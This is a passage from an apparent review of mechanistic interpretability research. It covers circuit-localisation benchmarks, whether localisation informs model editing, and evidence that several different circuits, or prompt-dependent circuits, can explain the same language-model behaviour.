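*InterpBench* (2024) tried to make such models more realistic with 86 small "semi-synthetic" transformers. Most were trained to carry out the same computation as a compiled program, in the same places. The training procedure swaps activations between prompts and penalises the model if its output does not change as the program predicts. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary models. ACDC identified the known circuits about as well as EAP-IG and substantially better than subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which parts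 to keep.

Researchers can also use known circuits as examples to train a localisation method. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 25 semi-synthetic models with labelled circuits and tested it on 16 others. They measured its success by AUROC, roughly the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, and it was 0.926 when they removed the connections that let the network share information between edges.

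The network was not tested on naturally trained models, for which there is no established way to obtain the correct circuit. A method trained on models that people designed might partly learn how those people tend to lay out circuits, which would not help with a naturally trained model.

### A benchmark on ordinary models

*MIB* lets researchers compare methods on ordinary models as well. Its circuit track covers identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Every method must use the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and the organisers keep one test set private.

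The best scores in the original 2025 comparison left little room for improvement on the older tasks. On the indirect-object task, EAP-IG had a circuit-model distance (CMD, where 0 is best) between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It did worse on the hard half of ARC, scoring 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Three teams entered eight methods in a shared task on the benchmark later that year. One team combined the scores from several methods. Another resampled the prompts, discarded edges whose scores changed sign, and chose among the remaining edges with an optimisation procedure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that both approaches brought gains, but that there was no clear winner. The second team's method lowered CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but its CMD on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.45, compared with 0.14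 for EAP-IG.

The combined methods did best on CPR, which measures how well a circuit performs the task. One scored 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Circuits that score this far above 1 perform the task well but don't closely match the full model's behaviour.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and the second best on the other two. RelP and EAP-IG can therefore both score well on the benchmark, although Li and Subramani found that they select mostly different components.

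### Whether success on built-in circuits carries over

*InterpBench* presents its models as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on small, simple models will also fail on advanced ones. Even if that is right, a method could succeed on these models and fail elsewhere, because each of them performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many.

The results in *MIB* cast doubt on the argument in both directions. *MIB* includes four ordinary models and one trained with a built-in circuit for identifying indirect objects. The table compares scores on this model with CMD on the same task in the four ordinary models.

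| Method | Built-in circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Gemma-2, CMD | Llama-3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Information flow routes, a method that compares one component's output with a later component's input, tied with EAP-IG on the built-in circuit but did worse than random scores on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Patching every edge did worse than random scores on the built-in circuit but had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 small.

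This evidence comes from a single built-in circuit. The metrics also differ, since AUROC measures whether a method found the right edges and CMD measures whether the circuit behaves like the model. The patching experiments used fewer prompts because they are slow. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a good score on a built-in circuit predicts a good score on a natural model. The shared task adds nothing to this comparison because none of its entries had a score for the built-in circuit.

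Circuit evaluation also seems less reliable on natural models. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equally large circuits that the same method had found for the same task, and checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, and which more often gave the model's answer on new prompts. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, the two measures disagreed on 18.0% of pairs for four tasks in naturally trained models, compared with 8.7% for ten semi-synthetic models. With zero ablation, the rates were 41.2% and 28.9%.

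Many of these disagreements were small. When activations from other prompts were used as replacements in natural models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers on average only one to two percentage points less often than the other circuit, and the test set had just 100 prompts. The tasks also differed between the two groups of models. Matching the model's answers is evidence that a circuit contains the right mechanism, but not proof.

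Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation disturbs the components inside a circuit by changing their inputs, and that some circuits tolerate this better than others. They selected 100 pairs of circuits with a persistent disagreement and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, faithfulness then favoured the circuit that had matched more answers. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, which makes a high success rate less surprising, but counted a success only if the same set also worked on held-out prompts.

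Their results also show that the two kinds of reference circuit differ in how reliably they reproduce the model's answers. With everything else ablated, the built-in circuits gave the model's answer on at least 97% of held-out prompts. Among the published circuits for natural models, the one for indirect objects did so on 99%, but the docstring circuit did so on only 34%. A method that finds a different circuit for the docstring task may therefore be wrong, or it may have found a better circuit.

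### Localisation and editing

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact is the best place to change it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could recall correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, the patching method from the original work on factual recall. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Next, they used ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix in one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at different layers to check whether it worked best where tracing had located the fact.

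Locating a fact with causal tracing did little to predict how well an edit to it would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13), and most other layers showed almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

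ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing was also a poor predictor with other editing methods, other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. This last task closely resembles causal tracing and showed the clearest relationship between tracing results and editing success, but tracing still explained only about 3% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

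Causal tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact while the model processes a sentence. Editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places need not coincide, because information builds up over many layers and a strong change in one layer may override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues therefore did not conclude that causal tracing gives wrong answers. Tracing had also helped by pointing to the last token of the subject as an important position, and edits aimed at that token work better on average.

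Makelov and colleagues later suggested a mechanism based on their work on subspace patching. An edit like ROME's has much the same effect as patching a single direction inside an MLP block, so it can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use to recall the fact. On this view, a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

Li and Subramani connect the result to their finding that tasks share most of their components. If the same MLP block serves many tasks, editing it may change unrelated behaviour even when the localisation is correct. They suggest precise edits will need a finer unit than whole components, although their experiments removed components and did not edit any facts. Their neuron circuits were more specific, but varied so much between prompts that it is unclear which neurons to edit.

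## When several different circuits explain the same behaviour

Repeated extractions can return different circuits because the researchers used too few prompts (sampling noise), or because several circuits fit the evidence equally well (non-identifiability). Suppose a researcher wants to know two quantities but can measure only their sum. A few noisy measurements might put the sum anywhere between 4 and 6. More measurements would narrow it down to 5, but the researcher still couldn't tell whether the quantities are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

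### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, largely removed sampling noise by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR has only four input combinations, so a shortage of data cannot explain any ambiguity. The circuits here consist of single neurons and the connections between them.

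The researchers first ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always agreed with the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with a logic formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they patched a neuron's activation, made the matching change in the formula, and checked that the network and the formula still gave the same output. Both formulas they tried passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

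A second XOR network of the same size shows how such ambiguity arises. One of its circuits had 24 interpretations. Two neurons in its first hidden layer, here called N1 and N2, are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To interpret a neuron as a gate, the researchers choose a dividing line and count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. For N1, two lines work:

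- A line at −0.003 separates "both inputs are 1" from everything else, which makes N1 a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1).
- A line at 0.321 separates "both inputs are 0" from everything else, which makes N1 a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0).

N2 can also be either NAND or NOR. If N1 is NAND, N2 can be NOR, and the other way round. A later neuron, N3, is 0 when N1 and N2 differ, and the output is the opposite of N3.

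| Inputs | N1 as NAND, N2 as NOR | N1 as NOR, N2 as NAND | N3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree about N1 and N2 whenever exactly one input is 1, but both reproduce the network perfectly. Other interpretations also use a fourth neuron and give a different formula for the same output.

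Some of this disagreement comes from forcing a graded signal into two values. The single description "N1 and N2 both become less active as the number of 1s rises" covers both columns of the table. The large counts therefore include many explanations that a person might consider variants of one idea, although Méloux and colleagues excluded trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

A stricter test leaves fewer explanations, but still more than one. The second network had 114,230 circuit interpretations, but only four of 56 XOR formulas passed the interchange interventions, in 12 placements. The formula search also covered a narrower range of algorithms, so the stricter test does not account for the whole reduction.

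When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This could matter for language models, which use the same components for many tasks.

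Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it exhaustively, but its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The results show that several explanations can meet the usual criteria, but not how often this happens in language models, because none of these networks was a transformer.

### Copying common and rare words

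Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a sequence-copying task and varied only the frequency of the words. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model then had to produce the target.

The researchers sorted words into four groups by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and matched the groups for word length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four groups in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each combination of the five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

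Taken alone, the first results could suggest that the model handles rare words with separate mechanisms. Two circuits for the same frequency group overlapped slightly more than circuits for different groups, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer groups were 92% accurate on the two more common groups, but circuits for the more common groups were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones.

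To test this, the researchers started with a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. It would be 100% if the added edges helped every condition equally, and close to zero if they helped only their own.

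| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

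Adding the same number of random edges gained only one to three points. The researchers call the mismatch "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but do not behave that way.

The test probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, including many that other conditions shared, although the paper describes the added edges as found in only one condition. The gains equal the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add shared edges, the high transfer is less surprising, but it still shows that circuits with an overlap of only 0.37 can substitute for each other.

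The universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, was too strict a definition of what the circuits share. By itself it recovered little of the largest model's accuracy, whereas the edges found in at least three conditions worked almost as well as the full circuits in the four larger models. This suggests that each extraction finds most of a shared set of useful edges but misses a few, so requiring an edge to appear every time discards edges that matter.

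### How small a difference the test could detect

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it would have detected specialisation if there were any to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-condition advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models showed a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points.

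This advantage disappeared when they set the missing edges to zero, so they attribute it to the ablation method. But zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so there was little performance left to compare. With averages instead of zeros, the advantage in those models was larger, about five to seven points, but not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation is therefore still possible.

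The researchers also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue called for copying a token from the prompt, and the other for ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised pairing. In six of the models, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. Before searching for circuits, the researchers therefore knew that these six models used different mechanisms for the two tasks.

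The same procedure then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule. Transfer efficiency was −6%, so the edges for one rule did not help with the other. This makes it unlikely that the procedure would miss two completely separate copying mechanisms. But the contrast between attention heads and MLP blocks is about as stark as possible, so the control doesn't show that the procedure would detect a subtler difference.

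On the second task, subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency ranged from 94% to 99%. The own-condition advantage was at most 1.9 points and was statistically significant only in the 410-million-parameter model. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

In a test that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency group. However, they measured this at the layer where it worked best, usually close to the output. The stream may already contain the finished answer there, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model found it.

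The models' predictions did settle later for rare words, 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The cause is unknown. The circuits in this study did not distinguish between token positions or between learned features, so differences could also exist there.

### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. Their method learns an on-off switch for every edge in GPT-2 small. It rewards a circuit for doing the task with all other edges set to zero, for being small, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task. They call a circuit that works alone a "sheaf". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

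On the indirect object task, the researchers found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 0.04, while two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The circuits' components overlapped more, at 0.64, so they mostly connect the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways. The penalty explains part of the difference, since two circuits the researchers found without it from different random starts overlapped by 0.19. The researchers found similarly low overlaps on grammar tasks and the docstring task.

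Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. However, those 11 edges look much like a core, because on their own they produced the right name more than 90% of the time.

They then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. This three-edge circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The result is odd because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer by lowering the logit of the name it attends to.

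The ablation method probably explains this, though the explanation is untested. In the three-edge circuit, no information from the prompt reaches the part of the head that controls attention, so the head should attend to every word about equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the circuit finds the answer differently from the intact model.

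Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no single edge is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the edges must also matter in some other way. When all three were forbidden, the search found good circuits only if the researchers treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

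The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A network with E edges contains "E choose s" different circuits of s edges. Suppose that the edges' effects on the output roughly add up, and that a researcher ignores differences smaller than δ. The number of effects that the researcher can tell apart is then at most

(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ, with 2sB/δ rounded up,

where B is the largest effect of any edge and D is the number of output values compared across all prompts. If there are more circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect, just as two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. If there are enough circuits to spare, two of these will also have few edges in common.

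This counting argument shows only that the two circuits behave like each other. The theorem separately assumes that they behave like the full model, which is what makes them explanations. The limit on distinguishable effects rises steeply with D, so adding prompts makes it harder to guarantee that two such circuits exist.

### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

The second, narrower study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined how many different groups of neurons could change a particular answer. Yavuz used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father.

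For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the correct one, "Scar". The method worked in 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

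Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit boundary after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

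Simple arithmetic could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin is 2, any four neurons can change the answer, and the 12 neurons can be split into three such groups. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must share at least two. The neurons' real effects were not equal, but adding up their individual effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well.

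The separate groups may therefore each contribute part of a larger sum rather than being competing mechanisms, and either part is enough to change the answer when the model only slightly favours it. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from unrelated two-fact questions also lowered the margin substantially. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but this doesn't establish which neurons produce it.

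### Redundant pathways, arbitrary choices or weak criteria

These studies are consistent with three explanations for why different circuits work equally well. The model may contain several pathways, the localisation method may choose arbitrarily among equivalent circuits, or circuits may meet the criteria without describing what the model does. More than one of these explanations can be true.

Self-repair shows that models have some redundancy. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits they found, unlike backup heads, are all active during normal operation. If so, one circuit should keep working after researchers remove another. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two indirect object circuits, 93% of the second circuit's edges remained, along with most of the rest of the network, but accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the 96 edges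 that the two circuits share are essential, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task, so it was biased against finding fully independent pathways.

In the copying study, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to below 0.5% for the other six. The models may have spare edges, but the results show no sign of a complete second copying mechanism that works when the first is removed.

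Arbitrary choices by the extraction method are the explanation that best fits the copying results. Circuits differed even when the researchers drew new prompts from the same frequency group, and a circuit from one draw worked almost equally well on prompts from another. When the researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG, between 59% and 84% of those found in only one condition fell below the cut-off, while edges in the universal core ranked well above it. Slight differences between prompts could therefore decide which borderline edges are included in a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports unstable extraction and multiple valid circuits, but not independent pathways in the model. They say that establishing such pathways would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

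Several circuits may explain the same behaviour because the criterion for accepting a circuit is too weak. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the indirect object task with different random seeds. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. The stricter criterion seems to rule out many of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that it retains edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more consistent than they are. Both effects could contribute, and a higher overlap does not by itself show that a circuit is more accurate. But the three-edge circuit is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, especially with zero ablation.

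### The limits of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which researchers test with interchange interventions, is one of the stricter criteria. It treats an explanation as an algorithm and an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations, but the definition doesn't.

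Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables is unrestricted. Intuitively, if the activations still distinguish every input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. A perfect match can therefore reflect the map's computation more than the network's.

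Allowing only simple maps blocks the most extreme cases, but it assumes that models store information in a simple form, which needs its own evidence. If a linear map fails and a more complex one succeeds, the model may encode the variable non-linearly, or the complex map may be calculating it. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how models encode information, though they do not reject it.

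Simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. In the second XOR network, several of the competing placements assigned each step of the formula to a single neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Interchange interventions, as researchers normally use them, test only the parts included in the explanation.

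### When one sufficient circuit is enough

Whether non-identifiability matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, even if other explanations would work equally well. They see this view in the dispute over subspace patching, where one side defended its explanations partly by arguing that they were useful for prediction and control. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

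Finding a second circuit, like finding unstable edges, does not undermine the claim that a small part of a network can perform a task. One circuit may also be enough to predict the model's behaviour on similar prompts, if researchers test those predictions directly.

Uniqueness matters more when researchers claim to have found the algorithm that the model uses. In the XOR networks, two people could apply the same criteria to the same neuron and assign it different functions. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

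To compare circuits from two conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other condition's prompts, extracting at least three circuits per condition, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

Having several sufficient circuits matters most in practice when someone wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one circuit may leave another that can produce the same output. A high faithfulness score for the first circuit does not show whether another exists. Researchers can check by disabling the circuit, testing whether the behaviour persists, and then searching the rest of the network for another circuit that can produce it.

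## When one task is carried out in different ways on different prompts

Extractions can also return different circuits because the model handles prompts in different ways. Most localisation methods cannot reveal this, because they average each edge's score over the whole dataset and return a single circuit. If half of the prompts rely on one mechanism and half on another, the edges of both mechanisms get fairly high average scores, and the circuit is likely to combine the two mechanisms.

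### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used EAP-IG to find one circuit for addition, one for entity binding, and one for a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each task. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
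|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit worked on the other task, yet the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in the other two circuits: it shared 15% only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both, while 2% were in neither. Other pairs of tasks, two other models and other scoring methods gave similar results.

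A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that all the prompts in a dataset rely on one mechanism. A researcher who did not know about the mixture might try to interpret this circuit as a single algorithm.

### Variants of the same task

Prompts for a single task can differ in wording and content. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, letters instead of names, or passive sentences instead of active ones. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

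| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Results also varied widely by task. Every pair of copying variants transferred in both directions, but only three of the 21 indirect object pairs did.

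A one-way transfer is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a harder variant may need everything an easier one needs and more. In one of the Llama experiments, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence, though their circuits still had a median overlap of 0.45. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their edges. The median was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap alone could not distinguish those two groups.

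Some differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for naming the object in the first box scored 0.93 on prompts about that box but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily with the distance between boxes, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This looks more like a changing blend of several mechanisms than a switch between two. Rai and colleagues cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

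The allowance for chance covered the choice of test prompts but not the instability of the extraction. A second circuit extracted from the same variant might also have scored slightly lower than the first, so some of the narrower failures may come from the extraction rather than the model. That instability is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 0.93 to 0.27.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

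Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging the scores. Their version of this idea, DCD-Cluster, works as follows.

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges these are.
3. Compress these long lists of edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
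5. Find a circuit for each group with an existing localisation method.

In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of indirect object and copying prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The circuits for each task were faithful on that task's prompts and scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts.

The results were less clear within a task. For all seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly put the two variants into different groups. But the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants for only four of those pairs, and splitting the prompts at random produced a visible boundary for two. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method was not consistently better than a random split.

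The groups do not prove that the model uses different mechanisms, and Rai and colleagues treat them only as hypotheses. Clustering algorithms return groups even when the differences between prompts are gradual. For the variants, the researchers also set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, because an automatic rule split the data too finely. If attribution scores misrepresent what the model does, the groups will too.

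### Name order and wording

The indirect object task gives an example of such groups. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, a method that needs no corrupted prompts. ACC++ starts with an attention head and a word the head attends to. It then splits the residual stream into signals, each of them one earlier component's output along one direction the head can read. It removes the most influential signals until the calculated attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method continues backwards from the components that sent them.

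The prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders. The right answer, Mary, comes first in "Mary and John … John gave" and second in "John and Mary … John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each name order, with no obvious grouping by wording. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, they formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording. The circuits for one task can therefore cluster differently in two models of similar size.

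The two clusters in GPT-2 small used many of the same heads, including name mover 9.9, but this head received very different signals in each cluster. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals. When the answer came second, a key signal marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer came first, the signals seemed to reflect more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. They conclude that GPT-2 small has distinct mechanisms for the two orders, though they call the automatic descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

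A single mechanism can also produce different signals. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on which position to avoid, so their signal has to change when the names swap places. The signals reaching head 9.9 for the two name orders pointed in roughly opposite directions, as one might expect if a single direction distinguished the first name from the second. The clusters show that the circuits differ reliably between name orders, but not whether the algorithm also differs.

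Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and studied mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by sentence structure, including name order, and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but often with language-specific signals. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, although this comparison rests on only six pairs among four languages.

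### Templates with almost no shared edges

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in subject-verb agreement. They used their conductance method to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from many templates such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template for indirect objects and the greater-than task, and in the 160-million-parameter Pythia.

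Transfer failed badly for one pair of prompts. "The senators like to watch television shows and" calls for a plural verb, while "The teachers the parent" calls for a singular one, as in "The teachers the parent likes". Their circuits had an overlap of only 0.13. The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| | "The senators like …" | "The teachers the parent" |
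|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit reversed the model's preference on the teachers prompt. In the other direction, the transfer worked fairly well despite the small overlap.

Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of templates is unlimited. This would make it risky to steer a model by changing a circuit, since the change might have the opposite effect on an unfamiliar sentence. But all those templates could share a small number of circuits. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small fell into two main groups, and a researcher could plausibly study both. Steering would still be risky, because nobody can tell in advance which group a new template will fall into.

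Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues had trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, which makes task circuits smaller. The circuits may shrink because the model has merged its separate ways of handling each template. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a sparse one that had similar test performance and 3.7 million non-zero parameters out of 110 million. On closing a string with the right quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On a task that involved the keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

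Among models with sparse weights alone, cutting the non-zero parameters from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap between templates from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But circuits for different tasks also became more alike, so overlap may have risen simply because the sparser model had fewer components available.

### Why rewording seemed harmless in another study

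These results appear to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, who found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 when they reworded the prompts and 0.56 when they resampled the original ones. They did not reword the agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different experiments. The gap is wider for the five combinations of model and task tested both ways, where the averages are 0.80 and 0.43.

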